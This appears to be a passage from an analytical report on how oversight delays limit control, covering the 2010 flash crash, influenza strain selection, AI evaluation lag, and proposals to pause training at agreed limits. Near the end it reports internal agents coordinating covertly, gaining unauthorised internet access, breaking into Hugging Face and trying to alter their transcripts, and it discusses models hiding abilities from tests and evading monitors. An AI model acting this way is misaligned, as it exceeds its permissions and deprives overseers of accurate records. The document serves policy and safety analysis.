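
g × τ < 1

The delay therefore has to be shorter than 1/g, or about 1.44 doubling times.

An example shows where this limit comes from. Suppose y grows by 10% a month, and the correction exactly cancels that growth when measurements are up to date. If y is drifting upwards by one unit a month and the measurements are five months old, they are five units too low, so the correction falls short by 10% of five units, or half a unit a month. That is too little to sustain a drift of one unit a month, so the drift dies away. If the measurements are 20 months old, the correction falls short by two units a month and the drift gets faster. The break-even delay is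 ten months, which is 1/g.

A stronger correction seems the obvious remedy, but it overshoots. When y reaches zero, the overseer is still acting on old measurements of a large y, and pushes it past the target in the other direction. The swings grow if the delay is longer than

arccos(g/k) / √(k² − g²)

| Strength of correction relative to growth (k/g) | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.35 doubling times |
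| 2 | 0.87 doubling times |
| 5 | 0.40 doubling times |
| 10 | 0.21 doubling times |

For example, a short stick is harder to balance on a fingertip than a long one, as *Noise and Financial Stylized Facts* notes in describing experiments with sticks 39 and 62 centimetres long. The short stick's tilt doubles about every 0.11 seconds and the long one's about every 0.14 seconds, so the short stick's tilt grows by a larger factor within the same reaction time.

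More sophisticated corrections can tolerate longer delays. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) cites a limit of 2/g, or 2.9 doubling times, for a system with a single source of growth. This limit applies to any linear controller that must handle every delay up to the maximum. If the overseer knows the exact delay, prediction can help further. Kunisch and Rodrigues base each correction on an estimate of where the system will be when the correction arrives, including the effect of corrections already on their way. But measurement errors grow with the system, so an error of 1% becomes 8% over three doubling times.

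The equation also assumes that growth stays exponential and that corrections can be as large as necessary. It barely applies to a developer who wants a system's abilities to keep rising and only needs to catch its faults. And it leaves out the option of stopping the process altogether.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 5% in five minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, spent months working out why. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of their report.

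At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. They were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began to resell them. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

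From 2:41 to the end of 2:44, the price fell by about 3%. It then fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds, about nine times as fast. In those 15 seconds, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, because they were mostly selling to one another.

At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* explains that this safeguard is meant to interrupt chains of automatic sell orders, in which each sale lowers the price enough to trigger the next. The limit was a move of six index points, or roughly half a per cent. During the pause, traders could submit and cancel orders, but no trades took place until an auction had set a new starting price. The price then steadied and by 3:08 had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

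No human supervisor could have kept up with the trading itself. *The Five-Second Pause*, MacKenzie's essay on the crash, puts the fastest human reaction, to a sudden sound, at around 140 milliseconds. One London trading platform could have processed over 1,000 orders in that time. The exchange had automated both the measurement and the pause, which left people five seconds to decide whether to buy. The pause stopped the fall while they decided, without making them decide any faster. In the formula 2^(L/D), it made D very long instead of making L short.

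The timing supports the view that the pause helped. The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes while prices rose, so the recovery didn't depend on the program stopping. But this was a single event, and low prices might have attracted buyers anyway.

The pause covered only the futures. Many firms' systems for trading individual shares had also stopped automatically, each by its own rules, and people had to decide whether to restart them. They wondered whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been some disaster they hadn't heard about. The market stayed open with hardly any buyers. Shares in the consultancy Accenture dropped from about $40 to one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from where the shares had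 started.

A pause therefore works badly if firms stop separately while the market carries on. In June the regulators approved a common rule that halts trading in a share across all American exchanges for five minutes if its price has moved 10% in the previous five minutes. They also clarified the rules for cancelling trades, which shortens the human part of the lag because traders have one less thing to check before they return.

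MacKenzie was uneasy that five seconds could count as ample time for people to think. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are especially likely in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because people need time to understand a fault in a complex system and tight coupling doesn't give them that time. MacKenzie acknowledged that nobody had tested this theory very systematically. The crash fits it quite well, though, because the single futures exchange could detect its own problem and stop, while the interconnected share markets took until about three o'clock to recover.

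### Choosing influenza strains

Nobody can pause the evolution of influenza viruses while a vaccine is being made, so vaccine makers have to target the strains expected to circulate later. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends strains each February for the northern winter and each September for the southern one. Companies then have to develop, produce and license the vaccines. Meanwhile, natural selection favours viruses that existing immunity recognises poorly.

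WHO chose the vaccine strains for the 2025–26 season before a new branch of H3N2 influenza, subclade K, emerged.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 1 March 2025 | WHO announces strains for the northern winter of 2025–26 |
| July 2025 | Scientists detect subclade K |
| 26 September 2025 | WHO chooses a close relative of subclade K for the southern winter of 2026 |
| December 2025 | Influenza detections peak worldwide |
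| 27 February 2026 | WHO chooses subclade K itself for the northern winter of 2026–27 |

The first northern vaccine designed to match subclade K was therefore for a winter more than a year after its discovery.

Laboratory tests suggested that the 2025–26 vaccine was a poor match. In these tests, scientists infect ferrets with the vaccine strain and measure how far they can dilute the animals' blood serum before it stops blocking a virus. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) reports that serum against one of the strains used in 2025–26 blocked that strain at a dilution of 1 in 320, but blocked recent subclade K viruses at 1 in 40 at best. The serum was at least eight times weaker against the new viruses.

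The vaccine still protected people. *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* reports that the vaccine reduced the risk of influenza A by 25–45% across 19 European countries, much as in other seasons. *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025* reports that it reduced emergency visits and hospital admissions for influenza by 72–75% in children and 32–39% in adults. The benefit was smaller in Beijing, where *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K* found a 23.5% reduction among outpatients.

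These results show that a late response can still be useful, but they don't show how much the delay reduced protection. To measure that, researchers would need to know how well a vaccine against subclade K would have worked in the same winter.

A longer lag between choosing the vaccine strain and the flu season's peak raises the risk of a mismatch. According to *Reduced neutralising antibody responses against emerging 2025/26 influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 subclade D.3.1*, H3N2 viruses that differ substantially in how the immune system recognises them appear every 3.3 years on average. If they appear at random, the chance of one arising in the ten months between a February choice and a December peak is about 22%. If WHO could choose five months before the peak, the chance would be about 12%.

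Faster measurement would probably not save much time. Scientists found subclade K within months of the March announcement, and by September tests showed that the northern vaccine was a poor match for it. The decision is slower, because WHO makes it only twice a year. But more frequent meetings would achieve little unless companies could also produce a new vaccine faster, so production is the stage to shorten first.

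The traditional method grows the virus in hens' eggs, which can also make the vaccine a poorer match for the circulating virus. WHO reports that all the egg-grown samples of one emerging branch of influenza B had mutated at a site that affects how antibodies recognise the virus. WHO now also recommends strains for vaccines made from genetic material, which companies can produce without growing the virus.

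Subclade K might have missed the 2025–26 vaccine even if production had been quick. WHO knew about it in September and still chose a related strain for the southern hemisphere vaccine. The choice was reasonable, since ferret serum against the related strain recognised many subclade K viruses well. But it suggests that a new strain can take several months to go from discovery to selection, regardless of production speed.

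### When iteration fails

An overseer's speed doesn't help if nobody notices the fault. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) applies this point to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Wentworth thinks humanity probably survives advanced AI if trial and error works for alignment, so he wants researchers to concentrate on the ways trial and error could fail.

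Feedback can hide faults instead of removing them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers delete the messages, and the software fails silently. He argues that training AI on human ratings also hides faults, because it favours those that the raters overlook. This can happen without any intention to deceive, and he treats deliberate deception as a separate danger.

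Suppose tests can detect 100 faults in a system. For every ten that disappear from the tests, training has fixed nine and hidden one. When the tests find nothing, ten hidden faults remain. Shorter cycles bring the developers to that point sooner, but they don't reduce the number of hidden faults.

People can also fail to look for the right thing. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Some faults take too long to appear. Lead made petrol engines run more smoothly, but only a large test lasting decades would have revealed the harm. Some goals are also hard to measure. In an example Wentworth quotes from Christiano, people can learn by trial and error how to persuade a voter called Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether her election would help create the society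 he wants.

Finally, overseers may be unable to recover from the first failure. If AI abilities suddenly rise far enough, the system that makes that jump has to be safe on the first try.

The natural reply is that even if developers have only one chance with the most powerful system, they can learn from failures in weaker ones. Short cycles also help them find rare faults. A fault that occurs in one trial in 1,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 trials, but only a 5% chance of not appearing in 3,000. At the rate Karpathy expected from his agent, 3,000 trials would take about a month.

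This reply is convincing for faults that occur on a small scale, as most probably do. It is weaker for faults that depend on scale, such as the instability of large training runs, or on circumstances. The flash crash, for example, followed what looked like successful trials. In the previous year, the market had absorbed two sales of E-mini futures at least as large as the one that preceded the crash, one of them by the same company. In that earlier sale, the company took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, trading partly by hand and partly with programs that took price into account. On 6 May, it completed the whole sale in 20 minutes.

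Developers could make a system shut off automatically when its abilities exceed a set level, then study it with its speed or abilities reduced. Like the five-second pause, this would give people time to think. The shut-off would depend on a test that could detect the system's abilities even if the system tried to hide them.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 response to Wentworth, considers a more ambitious approach in which developers start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in situations like those in its training, then carefully extend that behaviour to all situations. The essay leaves open whether this could work, but calls trying to build a superintelligence of this kind "reckless and unwise".

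### How much warning is enough?

Fast feedback helps people steer only if they can see the fault, respond quickly enough, and undo whatever damage happens first. For a fault that grows steadily, a short formula connects these conditions. Let m be the level at which overseers can first detect the fault, and M the level at which its damage becomes irreversible. They can stop it in time if

L < D × log₂(M / m)

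If a test can detect the fault at 1% of the irreversible level, M/m is 100 and overseers have 6.6 doubling times to respond. That is more than six months if the fault doubles every month, and 46 days if it doubles every week. When m is above M, the damage is permanent before anyone can detect the fault.

Better tests compensate for faster growth only up to a point. If the fault starts growing twice as fast and the response takes as long as before, log₂(M/m) has to double, so M/m has to be squared. A test that could detect the fault at 1% of the irreversible level would now have to detect it at 0.01%.

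Shorter cycles allow more trials, which can reveal fainter faults and so lower m, and quicker repairs, which reduce L. But if the fault grows with each cycle, shorter cycles also reduce D. Overseers gain time overall only if their tests and responses improve enough to outweigh the faster growth.

Being able to undo damage raises M and can make up for a slow response. On the evening of the flash crash, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made at a price 60% or more away from the stock's 2:40 p.m. price. The buyer of a Sotheby's share at $99,999.99 therefore did not have to pay, but trades at prices 50% away stood.

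## Can evaluators, companies and governments keep pace with AI development?

Outside reviews of AI models currently take between two weeks and four months, and laws take years. In four months, the length of tasks the best models can complete roughly doubles.

### How long a review takes

The quickest reviews depend heavily on the developer. METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before the model's release. METR ran a few tests, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It called the result a preliminary assessment. METR also says on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may delay its measurements or lead it to skip a model.

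Reviewing a company's whole safety argument can take weeks. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is dated 11 February 2026, and METR (2026) published its review 29 days later. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI up to 16 March and was published 64 days later, on 19 May.

The review of Anthropic's next general risk report took longer still. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, and it covered only the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning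 threshold. If so, the public found out 113 days late. By then Anthropic had produced newer internal models, in August and September, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on data the company released in December.

METR spent most of those 113 days working inside Anthropic, which allowed a much more thorough assessment than ten days of testing could. Waiting can also provide evidence from a model's use after release. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the claim anyway, partly because nobody had reported the model automating any key field since its release. For a dangerous model, that kind of evidence would arrive too late.

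### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In July 2026 an amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The first high-risk duties will therefore begin more than six and a half years after the proposal, although other parts of the Act already apply.

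We can compare these delays with the pace of AI by using the doubling time of the time horizon, METR's best-known measure. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. METR's older estimate was seven months, according to the post *METR Time Horizons*. The table applies both doubling times to each delay.

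| Delay | Length | Growth if task length doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's access to Mythos 5.1 before release | 2 weeks | 1.08-fold | 1.05-fold |
| Anthropic's sabotage report to METR's review | 29 days | 1.18-fold | 1.10-fold |
| End of the four-company study to publication | 64 days | 1.44-fold | 1.23-fold |
| Anthropic's mid-July models to METR's review | 113 days | 1.90-fold | 1.44-fold |
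| EU postponement of the first high-risk duties | 16 months | 16-fold | 4.9-fold |
| AI Act in force to the first high-risk duties | 40 months | About 1,000-fold | About 50-fold |

Reviewers therefore describe models that are up to one doubling out of date, while legislators have to write rules for models many doublings ahead. A general duty, such as reporting serious incidents, should stay useful for longer than a rule about particular abilities. The table also understates the lag, because a review covers only the measuring stage and the rest of the response takes more time.

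Progress to longer tasks on a test doesn't necessarily mean equal progress at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. If these ratios stayed constant, the doubling time would be unchanged. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If so, the table overstates how much practical abilities improve during each delay.

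### Why the tests ran out

In April 2026 the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned that METR's chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete (*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). A test can't measure a time horizon much longer than its longest tasks, because a model that passes nearly everything could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. Anthropic had a similar problem because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests of research ability, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the company's report.

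In November, METR extended its test with more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

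Newsroom America connects this weakness to training. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, such as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Judgement is hard to test for a similar reason, since a person usually has to mark the answers.

Longer tasks also take more work to time. Suppose evaluators have three people attempt each of 20 tasks, and each attempt takes a 40-hour week, for a total of 2,400 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a year later the evaluators need tasks eight times as long, which take 19,200 hours, or about ten people working full-time for a year. Each attempt now lasts eight weeks, and hiring more people won't shorten it. Once tasks take four months, the time horizon doubles again during a single attempt.

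Evaluators can estimate the human times instead, but this makes the measurement less exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR's original method treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, and uses a rough estimate where nobody succeeded. Allowing for the uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is nearly five months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR's measure is therefore much better for judging the pace of progress than for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

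### Can observers speed up too?

AI could help the observers as well as the developers. Chan and colleagues note that it may accelerate safety research, and that AI systems have already outperformed human experts on one safety research problem. An agent can also run an existing test overnight. But METR's results suggest that AI can't yet help much with designing new tests, which evaluators need most now that the old ones are running out. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has found a reliable way to use AI to oversee other AI.

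Defences have the best chance of keeping up in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, where Chan and colleagues expect that threats and countermeasures could both develop at the speed of AI. If an agent can find a flaw in a program within minutes, another agent may be able to write the fix just as quickly.

People can still be slow to notice that a digital defence isn't working. Anthropic's filters, which are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, can screen each message almost instantly. But from May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on conversations with contractors, 133 million in all, according to The Next Web.

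AI systems may also interfere with the records that overseers use. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave cybersecurity tests to about 1,200 internal agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to alter the transcripts of their actions. An automated monitor can read transcripts and respond in seconds, but it will miss anything an agent has deleted from them.

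Observers have more time when a threat depends on physical work. Even if AI designs a new technology in a day, building it may require slow experiments, unusual materials and a supply chain. Superhuman ability may also appear in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it becomes general, which would give society more time to adapt.

But the defence may need more physical work than the threat. Chan and colleagues use the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus then copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Suppose design takes 60 days, and production and delivery take another 180. If AI cuts the design stage to one day, the whole response falls from 240 days to 181, a reduction of only about a quarter. The order in which abilities arrive also matters, because a model capable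 of designing viruses could appear before adequate safeguards against its misuse.

### Making the next step wait

If observers can't speed up enough, developers could wait for them. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed this in November 2026 when he published the company's pretraining loss. AI companies would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Then they would agree on the next limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal in full.

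One possible milestone is a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or program reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki expects the main current methods of auditing models to become less reliable, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested. He also expects further transformative abilities to appear when OpenAI's measure of loss falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. He doesn't know what those abilities will be, and says developers may not be testing for them yet.

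Cotra and Denain calculated a rate of 0.156 a year for the months since February 2026. At this rate, loss would cross that window in 47 days, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year. METR's review of the mid-July models took 113 days, so OpenAI could pass through the whole window before a review of that length was half finished.

A limit of this kind changes what determines the cycle time. Normally, a company starts its next step as soon as its researchers are ready. Under Pachocki's proposal,

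time between steps = development time or oversight time, whichever is longer

Suppose each step improves a model by 20%, and developers need two months to complete a step but observers need six months to examine it. Without a limit, the model improves threefold in a year, and developers complete three steps by the time observers have examined the first. If a limit holds developers to the observers' pace, they complete two steps a year and the model improves 1.44-fold. If AI then halves development time, the model would improve ninefold a year without the limit, but still only 1.44-fold with it. Only faster oversight can raise that figure, so companies would have a commercial reason to spend more on monitoring. They would also have a reason to declare a milestone complete too early, so someone else should judge whether they have reached it.

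In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that companies would keep accumulating better algorithms while training is paused, and could use them all at once if the agreement collapsed, for example after China stole them. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, companies could train an equally capable model with a ninth of the compute after a two-year pause. A series of closely spaced limits would let companies use that progress gradually, but only while they kept to the agreement. Stein-Perlman also doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming training is safe.

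Even closely spaced limits could permit a large jump in ability, because a small step in the measured quantity does not guarantee a small step in ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### What should a limit measure?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives the details.

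Kaplan's first objection is that pretraining loss does not capture improvements from reinforcement learning, such as those that separate o3 from GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Companies could also manipulate the measurement. Kaplan thinks they could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable, with almost no downside. Davidmanheim considers loss harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that a company could easily sabotage its score on a particular dataset.

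Honest companies would also need to agree on units. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per piece. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 900 on the same file, one that splits it into 1,000 pieces has an average loss of 0.90, while one that splits it into 1,300 has an average of 0.69, which falls within Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference.

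Kaplan's remaining objection is that if only pretraining had a limit, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to pursue the wrong things. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, which set tasks for a model and score its attempts, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica reports that Anthropic also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

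Kaplan wants companies to track three more things alongside loss: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would cover much of what loss misses, but each is hard to measure. Capability tests eventually become too easy to be useful, as METR found, and a model that is good at evading monitoring might also hide that ability from the test. METR spent eleven weeks with privileged access estimating the acceleration at Anthropic, and its estimate still had a wide range. Loss is a narrower measure, but it needs no human comparison and doesn't lose its usefulness in the same way, so it makes sense to keep tracking it.

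Stein-Perlman would rather limit compute, or require a delay before companies deploy new models. A cap on the compute used in each training run is probably easier to check than a model's abilities, but it has to be low enough to restrict development. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. These included models that advanced the frontier. A cap at that level would not have restricted them, and more efficient algorithms would let companies do more and more under any fixed cap.

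### Competition and verification

A company that stops at a limit alone gives its rivals time to overtake it, so Pachocki proposes limits for all developers. He acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's measurements reveals its progress to competitors, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later, which suggests that companies will sometimes reciprocate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported common limits and connected them to the White House Accord, in which AI companies had promised to develop safety standards. None of this commits a company to stop if stopping would hurt its business.

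A limit would also have to cover models that a company never releases, because they can speed up its research without outsiders seeing it. Anthropic's August, September and November models were still unreleased when it disclosed them in December. A rule that applied only at release would let a company complete several research cycles before anyone checked.

Independent evaluators could check internal models if companies gave them enough access. So far, their access has varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR had far more data and could tell readers whether important evidence was missing, but Anthropic's redactions still kept outsiders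 from checking most of it.

A loss limit might be easier to verify without revealing secrets. An auditor could keep a private sample of text, run each large model on it, and publish only whether the model had crossed the limit. Companies couldn't tune their models to a sample they had never seen. The auditor would still need to know that each company had submitted all its models and had not deliberately made their predictions worse.

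Governments can require access that companies might otherwise refuse. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure. They suggest standard reports to governments and outside auditors on how much research AI does, how quickly algorithms improve, how companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI labour, and incidents with internal models. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full findings, which could be quicker than passing a new law but would provide only one set of measurements.

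Because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence appears. Before the flash crash, the Chicago exchange had similarly decided which price movement would stop trading and for how long. An AI law could specify the measurement, the limit and the response before any model reached that limit. Governments would then wait weeks or months for evaluators' results instead of years for new legislation.
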